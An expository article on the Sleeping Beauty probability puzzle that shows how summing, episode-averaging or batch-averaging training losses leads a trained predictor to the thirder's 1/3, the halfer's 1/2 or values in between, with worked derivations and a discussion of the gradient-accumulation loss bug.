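# How Summing or Averaging Training Loss over Repeated Episodes Sets a Model's Self-Locating Credences

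## The Sleeping Beauty problem and how a predictor is trained

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, a person must say how confident she is that a coin landed Heads without knowing how many times experimenters have already woken her. Philosophers have argued about it since 2000, mostly over whether the answer is 1/3 or 1/2. A machine learning program trained by scoring each of its predictions can end up in the sleeper's position, and the answer it learns then depends on how its developers combine the scores.

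A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most credences concern what the world is like, but a self-locating (or "anthropic") credence depends on uncertainty about when or where one is, or which of several copies one is. Conditionalisation, the usual rule for revising beliefs, can fail for such credences. It tells a believer who receives new evidence to adopt the credence she previously gave a claim on the supposition of that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives a simple example in which a professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon. The professor ought to lose that certainty as the morning passes, but conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, and the Sleeping Beauty problem prompted much of that work.

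### One third or one half

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention. Robert Stalnaker had named it, after hearing of similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking. They then toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands Tails. Beauty knows all this in advance. The puzzle is what credence she should give to Heads when she wakes.

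She could be in any of three situations: Heads and Monday (H1), Tails and Monday (T1), or Tails and Tuesday (T2). Elga compares them two at a time.

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel the same to her, and the facts about the world would be the same on either day, so she should split her credence evenly. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).
2. Suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers can toss the coin on Monday night without changing anything that matters, so her credence in Heads would be her credence that a fair coin, soon to be tossed, will land Heads. That is 1/2. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).
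3. The three credences are equal and sum to 1, so P(H1) = 1/3.

A quicker argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would be Heads wakings. Elga mentions this argument but does not rely on it. People who answer 1/3 are called thirders.

Elga accepts an odd consequence of this answer. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, and she knows it will be 1/3 on Monday, though she will have learned nothing in between that rules out any way the world might be. Elga attributes the change to the day having become relevant. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the average of these, with weights of 2/3 for Monday and 1/3 for Tuesday.

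David Lewis replied in 2001 that the credence in Heads should be 1/2. Bostrom (2006) sets out the reasoning in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*. Before the experiment, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2. She already knows that she will wake, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, and her credence should stay at 1/2. Lewis also splits Tails evenly between the two days, which gives 1/2 for H1 and 1/4 each for T1 and T2. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she can rule out T2, and conditionalisation raises her credence in Heads to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

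Many philosophers object to that last number because it means Beauty favours Heads on a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. Lewis argued in its defence that the news gives her evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom replies that waking up inside the experiment also gives her evidence about where she is in time, and that Lewis gives no reason to count the evidence from the news but ignore the evidence from waking.

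Elga and Lewis both accept the even split between T1 and T2, but they start from different assumptions about Beauty's credence in heads. Elga assumes that it should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, while Lewis assumes that it should be 1/2 before she learns this. Under ordinary conditionalisation, she cannot have both credences, but double halfers hold that she should. A halfer is anyone who answers 1/2 on waking; on learning that it is Monday, a Lewisian halfer moves to 2/3 and a double halfer stays at 1/2.

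Double halfers need to explain why the usual calculation does not apply. Bostrom, one of them, argues that H1 and T1 describe a Beauty who does not know the day, so a Beauty who does know it has not learned "H1 or T1". Another option is the Halfer Rule, under which Beauty discards only the whole possible worlds that her evidence excludes, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. She wakes on Monday whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so learning that it is Monday excludes neither world. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) gives a counterexample with two fair coins. Beauty wakes on both days and sees one coin each day, without knowing which one. If she sees Heads, the rule removes only the world with two Tails, and her credence that the coins match drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing Tails also lowers it to 1/3, so she could have predicted the drop before looking.

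The thirder has awkward cases too. In Bostrom's extreme version of the problem, Tails leads to a million further awakenings. Elga's reasoning then gives Heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002 on waking, even though the coin is fair. The Lewisian halfer has a credence of 1/2 in Heads on waking, but raises it to 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 on hearing that it is Monday.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, says that most published positions are thirder and adds an argument against Lewis that uses Lewis's own principles. In it, Beauty has a lucid dream early on both days, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence about the coin, so she gives Heads a credence of 1/2, part of which goes to "Heads and Tuesday". Being woken rules out that possibility, so her credence in Heads must fall below 1/2. If she began with 1/4 on each of the four combinations of coin and day,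 it falls to exactly 1/3. A Lewisian can answer that a Beauty who dreams faces a different problem, and Ackermans spends much of the paper on that reply.

These answers follow from two general rules that Bostrom (2002) formulates in *Anthropic Bias*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers in her reference class, the set of observers she counts herself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats her own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Both rules can be applied to awakenings instead of observers. SSA gives each outcome of the coin its ordinary 1/2 and divides that share among the outcome's awakenings, so H1 gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. SIA first multiplies each outcome's share by its number of awakenings, so Tails counts double and every awakening gets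 1/3.

The rules apply to people as well as to days. In a thought experiment from Bostrom's book, a machine makes one person with a black beard and, depending on a coin toss, a second with a white beard. Someone who wakes in the dark and follows SSA gives probability 1/2 to being the only person, and raises it to 2/3 after seeing a black beard in the mirror, just as Lewis's Beauty does for heads on hearing that it is Monday. Someone who also follows SIA gives 1/3 before seeing the beard and 1/2 after. Bostrom rejects SIA because it would let a philosopher declare one cosmological theory a trillion times likelier than another, without any experiment, because it predicts more people.

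### Scoring a forecast

Working out which answer a machine would learn requires a way to grade probabilities. A scoring rule does this by assigning a number to a forecast and an outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if stating any other probability does worse. In their convention, higher scores are better. Most later work, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, treats the score as a penalty, as does machine learning, where the penalty is called a loss.

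Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let q be the forecast. The Brier score is (x − q)². The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. A cruder rule is the absolute error, |x − q|. *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (Kierland and Monton, 2003) uses the example of a forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. The table gives this forecaster's expected penalty for several announced forecasts.

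| Announced chance of rain | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.526 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.545 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

The expected Brier and logarithmic penalties are lowest at 0.8, the honest answer. For a forecast q, the expected Brier penalty is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which equals 0.16 + (q − 0.8)². The expected absolute error is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1, so a forecaster graded on it does best to forecast rain with certainty. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) show more generally that the best forecast under absolute error is 1 for any event with probability above 1/2 and 0 for any event with probability below 1/2.

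Both strictly proper rules are used in practice. The logarithmic score is known in machine learning as log loss or cross-entropy loss, and *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes it as a common choice for training neural networks to classify. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the negative Brier score as the reward for a language model that forecasts events. It also shows that a floor under the probability, which programmers sometimes add to avoid infinite penalties, can stop the logarithmic score from being proper. If the floor is 0.001, a forecaster who thinks an event has one chance in ten thousand scores better by reporting a probability of zero.

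A classifier trained with an improper scoring rule converges to the wrong probability even with infinitely many observations, although someone who knows the distortion can sometimes undo it (*A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, 2026). The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, which removes this source of error. If a predictor trained on either score converges to 1/3 or 1/2, the reason must be which outcomes it was trained on and how much each one counted.

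### From scores to training

For this purpose, a neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a passage of text, and returns a probability, using the same parameters for every input. Training starts with arbitrary parameter values and repeats the following steps. The network makes several predictions, a scoring rule assigns each one a loss, and the training program combines the losses into a single number. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that number, and takes a gradient step, which moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it.

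The smallest example has one parameter, the forecast q. It starts at 0.5, and the Brier rule scores it on ten days, eight of them rainy. The average loss changes with q at the rate 2(q − 0.8), which is −0.6 at the start, so raising q lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, q goes to 0.56, then to 0.608, and each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.8. The predictor learns the 80% chance of rain from the losses alone.

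If the predictor forecasts Beauty's coin from the same input on Monday and Tuesday, it must assign Heads the same probability on both days, whatever its parameters, because a fixed function gives the same output for the same input. Elga's drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were before she first fell asleep. A network that carries nothing over from one prediction to the next is in the same position without a drug. This requires that Monday's exchange stay out of Tuesday's input and that no gradient step occur between the two predictions.

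The two wakings do not have to be identical for the puzzle to arise, though. Kierland and Monton imagine a Beauty who wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, in an order she does not know, so the colour is no evidence about the day or the coin. A network could in principle give different answers to the blue and red inputs, but training would not push it to do so in any lasting way, because over many runs both colours occur with the same mixture of outcomes.

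An episode is one full run of a situation, here one coin toss and all the awakenings that follow it. An awakening is a point in an episode at which the predictor must answer from an input that it cannot tell apart from the inputs at other awakenings. A batch is the group of episodes whose losses the training program combines before it takes a gradient step. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast was 90%. For Beauty's coin, the frequency of heads depends on whether we count awakenings or episodes.

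In ordinary forecasting, it hardly matters whether losses are summed or averaged. Kierland and Monton give the case of Alice, who holds an opinion at two different times about a coin that lands Heads two times in three. If her credence in Heads is 1/2 both times, her expected Brier penalties total 1/2 and average 1/4. The total and the average are both lowest when her credence is 2/3, because she has two opinions to score however the coin lands. Beauty has one opinion to score on Heads and two on Tails, so the outcome she is predicting also determines how many times she is scored. The credence that training favours can therefore depend on whether the developer sums or averages the losses from her awakenings.

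## Summed loss gives one third and episode-averaged loss gives one half

The predictor cannot give one answer on Monday and another on Tuesday, so it gives the same credence in Heads, p, whenever it wakes, and training can adjust only p. Its penalty is s(p,1) if the coin landed Heads and s(p,0) if it landed Tails.

Suppose first that the training program adds up the penalties. A Heads episode has one awakening and costs s(p,1). A Tails episode has two awakenings and costs 2s(p,0). Half of all episodes are Heads episodes, so the expected cost of an episode is

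0.5·s(p,1) + 0.5·2s(p,0) = 0.5·s(p,1) + s(p,0) = 1.5 × [(1/3)·s(p,1) + (2/3)·s(p,0)].

The expression in square brackets is the expected penalty for forecasting an ordinary event with probability 1/3. Under a strictly proper rule, that penalty is lowest only when the forecast is 1/3, and multiplying it by 1.5 does not move the lowest point. The thirder's answer therefore minimises summed loss.

Now suppose that the program averages the penalties within each episode before doing anything else. A Heads episode still costs s(p,1), but a Tails episode costs only (s(p,0) + s(p,0))/2 = s(p,0). The expected cost becomes

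0.5·s(p,1) + 0.5·s(p,0),

which is the expected penalty for forecasting an event with a probability of 1/2. It is lowest at p = 1/2, the halfer's answer.

The argument requires only that the scoring rule be strictly proper. Under absolute error, which is not strictly proper, the summed loss is 0.5(1 − p) + p = 0.5 + 0.5p, so the best forecast is 0. The averaged loss is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.5 for every p, so training would not favor any forecast over another.

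### Brier loss and log loss

Kierland and Monton carried out this comparison for the Brier score. If Beauty answers 1/3, her expected total penalty is

0.5 × (2/3)² + 0.5 × [(1/3)² + (1/3)²] = 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3.

If the penalty is summed over awakenings, Beauty's expected penalty is 1/3 if she answers 1/3 and 3/8 if she answers 1/2. If it is averaged, her expected penalty is 5/18 if she answers 1/3 and 1/4 if she answers 1/2. Kierland and Monton leave the reader to verify that no third answer does better, which can be done by completing the square. If p is her credence in heads, the expected summed Brier loss is 1/3 + 1.5(p − 1/3)², which is lowest at p = 1/3, and the expected averaged loss is 1/4 + (p − 1/2)², which is lowest at p = 1/2.

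With log loss, the summed loss is −0.5 ln p − ln(1 − p). Its derivative, −0.5/p + 1/(1 − p), is zero when 1 − p = 2p, so the minimum is at p = 1/3. The averaged loss is −0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p), and its derivative is zero when 1 − p = p, so the minimum is at p = 1/2.

| Expected loss per episode | Answer 1/3 | Answer 1/2 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, summed | 0.333 | 0.375 | 1/3 |
| Brier, averaged | 0.278 | 0.250 | 1/2 |
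| Log, summed | 0.955 | 1.040 | 1/3 |
| Log, averaged | 0.752 | 0.693 | 1/2 |

The conditions 1 − p = 2p and 1 − p = p also describe when the updates during training balance. A network that forecasts a yes-or-no event usually computes an unrestricted number z and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With log loss, an awakening in a Heads episode pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p, and an awakening in a Tails episode pushes it down in proportion to p. Suppose the network outputs 1/2 and the program sums the losses. Each Heads episode pushes z up by 0.5 units, and each Tails episode pushes it down by 0.5 units twice. Heads and Tails are equally common, so z falls until p reaches 1/3, where the pushes balance. If the program averages the losses within each episode instead, a Tails episode pushes z down by 0.5 units in total, so a network that outputs 1/2 stays there.

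The summed log loss also turns up in a betting problem. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, lets Beauty stake a fraction f of her wealth on Tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − f, and Tails multiplies it by (1 + f)² because she bets twice. Over many repetitions, her wealth grows fastest if she maximises the expected logarithm of the multiplier,

0.5·log(1 − f) + log(1 + f),

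which is highest at f = 1/3. Substituting p = (1 − f)/2 turns this expression into a constant minus the summed log loss, so the bettor and the predictor are solving the same problem, and f = 1/3 corresponds to p = 1/3. Nobody has to decide in favour of a sum here. Beauty carries her wealth from one bet to the next, so her gains multiply and their logarithms add. Abramowitz also notes that the calculation comes out the same whether she uses a probability of 1/2 for Tails and counts two bets, or a probability of 2/3 and counts one.

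Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, compares summing and averaging for any strictly proper measure of accuracy, and has Beauty assign credences to the day as well as the coin. Under averaging, the situation H1 (Heads and Monday) has a weight of 1/2 in the expected score, while T1 and T2 (Tails on Monday and Tuesday) have 1/4 each. The best credences equal these weights, so Beauty gives 1/2 to Heads and 3/4 to Monday, which matches Lewis's full set of credences on waking. Under summing, all three situations have a weight of 1/2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 1/3 each, so Beauty gives 1/3 to Heads and 2/3 to Monday, which matches Elga's full set.

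Schwarz also considers scoring only Beauty's beliefs on Monday, which makes the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Beauty then wakes with credence 1/2 in Heads and is certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this steadfast halfing and rejects it because her beliefs on Tuesday would be badly wrong. A developer could accidentally train such a predictor by recording only the first answer in each episode. It would give the same forecasts of the coin as a predictor trained on episode-averaged loss, so the developer could tell them apart only by asking about the day.

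### More awakenings and weights in between

If Tails leads to N awakenings instead of two, the summed loss is 0.5·s(p,1) + 0.5·N·s(p,0), and the best credence in Heads is 1/(1 + N). The best credence is 1/5 with four awakenings and 1 in 1,000,001 with a million. Averaging divides the Tails loss by N, so the best credence stays at 1/2 for every N.

If a fraction h of the training episodes are Heads, summed loss gives a credence in Heads of h/(h + (1 − h)N), and averaged loss gives h. The coin used after training may have a different probability of Heads.

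The same calculations apply when the awakenings belong to different people instead of different days. In Kierland and Monton's Duplicating Beauty case, God tosses a coin and creates a copy of Beauty if it lands Tails. They point out that if God made 999 copies, the thirder's reasoning would give Beauty a credence of about 1/1000 in Heads, and that her credence would stay low even if the coin were biased towards Heads. If the coin lands Heads nine times in ten, for example, the summed answer is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 1000), which is just under 1%. They take this as a reason to average when the awakenings belong to different people. For a network, the copies would be parallel runs on the same input, and the training program can sum or average their losses just as it can with successive runs.

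Summing and averaging are two points on a continuous scale. Suppose that the program multiplies each loss in an episode of n awakenings by n^(−b), where b is a number the developer picks. A Heads episode has one awakening and a total weight of 1. A Tails episode with two awakenings has a total weight of 2 × 2^(−b) = 2^(1−b). The best credence in Heads is therefore

1/(1 + 2^(1−b)).

Setting b = 0 gives summed loss and a credence in Heads of 1/3, and setting b = 1 gives episode-averaged loss and a credence of 1/2. Setting b = 1/2 gives a credence of 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.414. If Tails leads to N awakenings, N replaces 2 in the formula.

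| Value of b | Credence in Heads, 2 awakenings on Tails | Credence in Heads, 100 awakenings on Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (summed) | 0.333 | 0.010 |
| 1/2 | 0.414 | 0.091 |
| 1 (averaged) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.990 |

A developer could arrive at b = 1/2 unintentionally by treating an episode's losses as the components of a vector and taking its length. Two equal losses of s then combine to √2·s, as they do with b = 1/2, and the credence in Heads is 0.414. No well-known position on Sleeping Beauty gives this value, but a predictor trained this way would learn it as readily as one trained on summed loss would learn 1/3. When b is above 1, a long episode counts for less in total than a short one, and the credence in Heads rises above 1/2.

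### A formula for any input

Real episodes contain many kinds of input, and an input may occur in some episodes and not in others. Let x be one particular input and N_x the number of awakenings in an episode at which the predictor receives it. Let W be the weight that the program gives to the loss at each of those awakenings, and let 1_H be 1 if the claim H is true in that episode and 0 if it is false. H can be any yes-or-no claim about the episode. Writing E for the average over training episodes, the best credence in H at input x is

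E[W·N_x·1_H] / E[W·N_x].

The derivation follows the one for the coin. The predictor gives the same answer q at every awakening with input x. Episodes in which H is true contribute E[W·N_x·1_H]·s(q,1) to the expected loss, and the others contribute E[W·N_x·(1 − 1_H)]·s(q,0). Dividing both coefficients by their sum, E[W·N_x], makes them add up to 1 and gives the expected penalty for an ordinary forecast. Because s is strictly proper, this penalty is lowest at q = E[W·N_x·1_H] / E[W·N_x]. If the weight varies within an episode, as it does when the program scores only the first answer, the total weight of the awakenings with input x replaces W·N_x.

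Two established ways of assigning self-locating credences are special cases of the formula. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) defines thirding as giving each outcome a credence proportional to its probability times the number of awakenings with the present information that it leads to, which is the formula with W = 1. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study players who forget. An information set is a set of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. Their "generalized thirding" divides the probability of reaching a given point by the expected number of visits to its information set, which also corresponds to W = 1. Their "generalized double halving" divides the probability of a whole course of play by the probability of entering the information set at least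 once. This corresponds to W = 1/N_x, since W·N_x is then 1 in every episode where x occurs. Ackermans's revision of Schwarz's measure uses the same weight, averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. If no input ever occurs twice in one episode, N_x is always 0 or 1, and generalized thirding and generalized double halving agree.

In the version with blue and red pyjamas, blue pyjamas occur in half of the Heads episodes and once in every Tails episode. For the input "blue", the Heads episodes therefore contribute E[N_x·1_H] = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the Tails episodes contribute 1/2. Summed loss gives a credence in Heads of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. Episode-averaged loss weights each awakening in a Tails episode by 1/2, which lowers the Tails contribution to 1/4 and raises the credence in Heads to 1/2. Both results match the version in which the two awakenings are identical.

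A less obvious case is a variant of the two-coin example in Conitzer's paper on the Halfer Rule. The experimenter tosses one coin for Monday and one for Tuesday, and wakes Beauty only on days whose coin landed Heads. When awake, Beauty forecasts the probability that the two coins match.

| Monday's coin, Tuesday's coin | Probability | Awakenings | Contribution if summed | Contribution if averaged |
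|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, Tails | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an episode with any awakenings, the coins match only if both land Heads. Summed loss therefore gives a credence of 1/2 that they match, and episode-averaged loss gives 1/3. Conitzer holds that any reasonable form of halfing must give 1/3 to each of the three remaining combinations, so episode-averaged loss again gives the halfer's answer.

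As targets of training, 1/3 and 1/2 are both ratios of expectations, so being such a ratio can't count against 1/3 alone. Some halfers object to 1/3 on this ground, and *A Little Reflection about the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2023) quotes a reviewer who accuses thirders of confusing a probability with a ratio of expectations. With summed loss, the thirder's number is the average number of Heads awakenings per episode, 1/2, divided by the average number of all awakenings, 3/2. With averaged loss, the halfer's number is the expected weight of the Heads awakenings, 1/2, divided by the expected total weight, 1. Dividing by 1 doesn't change the number, so the answer doesn't show that there was a division.

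The formula also shows that an episode's probability and its weight matter only through their product. If a thirder knows that the program will halve her penalties on Tails, her expected penalty for announcing p is (1/3)·s(p,1) + (2/3)·(1/2)·s(p,0). The two coefficients are equal, so she does best to announce 1/2. Conitzer proves more generally that when the payoffs from separate awakenings add up and no action affects later rounds, a thirder who considers only the effects of her present choice always maximises her expected total payoff, while a halfer who reasons in the same way sometimes does not. Under summed Brier loss, for example, this halfer announces 1/2 and has an expected loss of 3/8 per episode, whereas announcing 1/3 would reduce it to 1/3. The formula therefore determines the forecast that training favours, but a forecast of 1/2 is compatible with more than one underlying credence.

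### Which weights change the answer

Multiplying every loss by the same constant changes the speed of training but not the formula's result, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Under summed Brier loss, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is 3p − 1, so a gradient step from p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 takes p to 0.45. If the program halves all the losses, the same step takes p only to 0.475, but p still converges to 1/3. Doubling the step size restores the original updates.

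When all episodes have the same number of awakenings, averaging within episodes divides every loss by the same number and leaves the best credences unchanged. This is why adding and averaging gave the same result for Alice, who held two opinions however her coin landed. In the original two-coin example, Beauty wakes on both days and sees that day's coin, so averaging halves every loss. After she sees Heads, the best credence that the coins match is 1/2 under both methods. Training on episode averages therefore does not produce the Halfer Rule's answer of 1/3.

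A weight that depends only on the input cancels in the same way, even if it varies between inputs. Suppose the program triples the loss whenever Beauty wears blue. With summed loss, the contributions at "blue" become 3/4 for Heads and 3/2 for Tails, so Heads' share of the total is still 1/3. The contributions at "red" don't change. Tripling the loss makes the predictor learn its answer for blue faster without changing that answer.

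Now suppose the program triples the loss whenever the coin landed Heads, which Beauty cannot see. Heads then contributes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and Tails contributes 1, so the best credence in Heads rises to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The predictor receives the same input in both cases and cannot respond to the weight separately in each, so the extra weight has the same effect as extra Heads episodes.

A weight that is hidden from the predictor does not always change its credence. If the experimenters toss a second, unrelated coin and double all of an episode's losses when it lands Heads, the average weight is 1.5 for both outcomes of the first coin, and the credence remains 1/3. A weight can change the best answer at an input only if it is related to the claim being forecast in a way that the input does not already reveal. The factor 1/n in episode-averaged loss is such a weight, because the first coin determines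 n. If the input included n, it would reveal how that coin had landed, and no positive weights would change the best answer.

Giving Tails examples twice the weight is equivalent, in expectation, to including twice as many of them in the training data. Changing how common each label is in this way is an established practice in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* contains a theorem on how to change the share of negative examples so that a standard classifier makes the best decisions when some mistakes are worse than others. It also argues that such changes have little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, so we shouldn't assume that every learning method follows its weights closely. This may not apply to models trained by gradient steps on a weighted loss, since neither method works that way.

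The claim about visible weights holds only if the predictor can adjust its answer to one input without changing its answers to others. A forecaster with a single parameter, for example, might have to give the same chance of rain on cloudy and clear mornings. If rain follows 80% of cloudy mornings and 40% of clear ones, and both kinds are equally common, the best single forecast is 0.6. Tripling the losses on cloudy mornings raises it to (3 × 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7, even though the weight depends only on the visible sky. A network with enough parameters to treat the two kinds of morning separately has its lowest loss at 0.8 and 0.4 under either weighting.

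## Averaging over an episode, a batch or the whole dataset

When the training program scores more than one episode at a time, "the mean loss" can refer to at least three different numbers. For two episodes, one Heads and one Tails, with three awakenings in total, the summed loss is s(p,1) + 2s(p,0). Dividing this sum by the number of episodes, which does not depend on the coins, only rescales it, so the best credence in Heads is still 1/3. Averaging within each episode first still gives a best credence of 1/2.

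The remaining option, batch-averaged loss, divides the total by the number of awakenings, which gives [s(p,1) + 2s(p,0)]/3. The divisor is 3 here because one coin landed Heads and the other Tails. It would have been 2 after two Heads and 4 after two Tails, so batch-averaged loss differs from summed loss by more than a constant factor.

Developers of language models face the same choice. They score a model on each token, the word or word fragment it has to predict, and texts differ in length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares dividing the total loss by the number of tokens in the batch with averaging within each text first. The two methods differ by about one line of code, and most people do not know they are choosing between them. Here a text corresponds to an episode and a token to an awakening, although a model can usually tell the tokens of one text apart.

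### Repeating the experiment

Suppose a batch contains n episodes, of which T land Tails. It then contains n − T Heads awakenings and 2T Tails awakenings, or n + T in all, and the mean penalty is

[(n − T)·s(p,1) + 2T·s(p,0)] / (n + T).

For any T, the two weights add up to 1, so their averages over the coin tosses do too. The best credence in Heads is therefore E[(n − T)/(n + T)], the expected share of a batch's awakenings that are Heads awakenings. With two episodes, that share is 1 after two Heads (probability 1/4), 1/3 after one of each (probability 1/2) and 0 after two Tails, so the best credence is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

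The middle column of the table applies this formula. The right-hand column is an original calculation for a version in which Tails leads to 100 awakenings.

| Episodes in the batch | Best credence in Heads, 2 awakenings on Tails | Best credence in Heads, 100 awakenings on Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 5/12, or 0.417 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.373 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.353 | 0.017 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0.010 |

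A Tails episode adds an extra awakening to the divisor, which reduces the weight of each of its penalties. This effect shrinks as the batch grows, so the credence in Heads falls. In a batch of one episode, Tails raises the divisor from 1 to 2, which cancels the second awakening completely and gives the halfer's answer. In a batch of eight, getting Tails instead of Heads raises the expected number of awakenings only from 11.5 to 12.5, so the second awakening keeps most of its weight. For a large batch of n episodes, the credence exceeds 1/3 by roughly 4/(27n), which is about 0.0015 for a batch of 100.

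Batch size matters much more when episodes differ greatly in length. If Tails leads to 100 awakenings, averaging over batches of two episodes gives a credence in Heads of 0.255, nearly all of which comes from batches where both coins land Heads. Such a batch contains two awakenings and a batch with two Tails contains 200, but averaging gives both the same total weight.

Bostrom reached the same 5/12 without any scoring rule. In his N-fold version of the problem, Beauty goes through the experiment N times in consecutive weeks and cannot tell which run she is in. He gives each sequence of coin tosses its ordinary probability and splits that equally among its awakenings. For N = 2, each awakening gets 1/8 after two Heads, 1/12 after one Heads and one Tails, and 1/16 after two Tails, so the Heads awakenings add up to 5/12. Dividing a sequence's total penalty by its number of awakenings weights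 them in the same way, so the two methods agree for every N.

Bostrom uses this result to answer a betting argument. If Beauty bets on Heads at every awakening in a long series of runs, she loses about two thirds of her bets, which seems to refute the answer 1/2. He replies that, on his view, her credence in Heads should be 1/2 only for a single run and should approach 1/3 as the number of runs grows.

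Bostrom's N is the number of times Beauty goes through the experiment in her life, whereas n in training is the number of episodes the developer puts into each gradient step. A predictor trained on a million episodes in batches of two moves towards 5/12, even though about a third of the awakenings in its history were Heads awakenings. Bostrom's Beauty would give about 1/3 after the same history. The predictor therefore matches his view only if each batch is treated as a separate life, and changing the batch size, even just to save memory, changes the credence.

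Small batches are a realistic choice. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) find in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that language models train stably with batches as small as one example, contrary to conventional belief. If the developer stores each episode as one example, a batch of one gives a credence of 1/2.

At the other extreme, every batch can contain the whole dataset. The divisor is then the same at every step, so averaging only rescales the sum, and the best credence in Heads is the fraction of awakenings in that dataset that follow Heads. If the coin landed Tails in 480 of 1,000 episodes, the best credence is 520/1,480, or about 0.351. Averaging over batches of one episode would make it 0.52 on the same data.

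A developer can also get a credence of 1/3 from small batches by putting equal numbers of Heads and Tails episodes in each one. This is like another of Bostrom's cases, in which Beauty wakes once in every odd-numbered week and twice in every even-numbered week for 3,000 weeks. He gives a credence of exactly 1/3 to the week being odd. If every batch contains one Heads episode and one Tails episode, the summed loss is always divided by 3 and the best credence is 1/3, compared with 5/12 when chance decides the mix.

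### Splitting a batch into pieces

When a batch is too large for a computer's memory, programmers use gradient accumulation. The program processes the batch in pieces, adds up the updates computed from each piece, and changes the parameters only after the last one. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, part of the documentation for a widely used training library, describes a case in which four pieces of eight examples each are meant to have the same effect as one batch of 32.

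For years, when examples differed in length, common libraries gave different results for a batch processed in pieces than for the same batch processed whole. They averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which is not the same as averaging over the whole batch. In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a programmer on a PyTorch forum reported a starting loss of 4.0953 from four pieces of 16 examples and 4.0978 from sixteen pieces of four, although the effective batch size was the same. He traced the gap to the divisor. If one text has 7 tokens and another has 10, averaging them together divides both summed losses by 17, while averaging them separately divides one by 7 and the other by 10.

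For Beauty's coin, the best credence therefore depends on the size of the pieces. Each piece contributes its own mean, and the average of these means has the same expected value as the mean of a single piece. If a developer splits a batch of eight episodes into four pieces of two, the best credence is 5/12, compared with 0.353 for the unsplit batch. If each piece contains one episode, it is 1/2, however large the full batch is. This calculation is original but uses only the formula for n episodes.

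The error became widely known in October 2024. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning language models, credits one programmer with finding the error in 2021 and another with rediscovering it in October 2024. Unsloth kept the total batch size at 16 and found that training loss was higher when the batch was split into more pieces. When it removed the divisor altogether, the loss curves coincided. Unsloth worked with Hugging Face to correct Hugging Face's library and announced the fix on 17 October.

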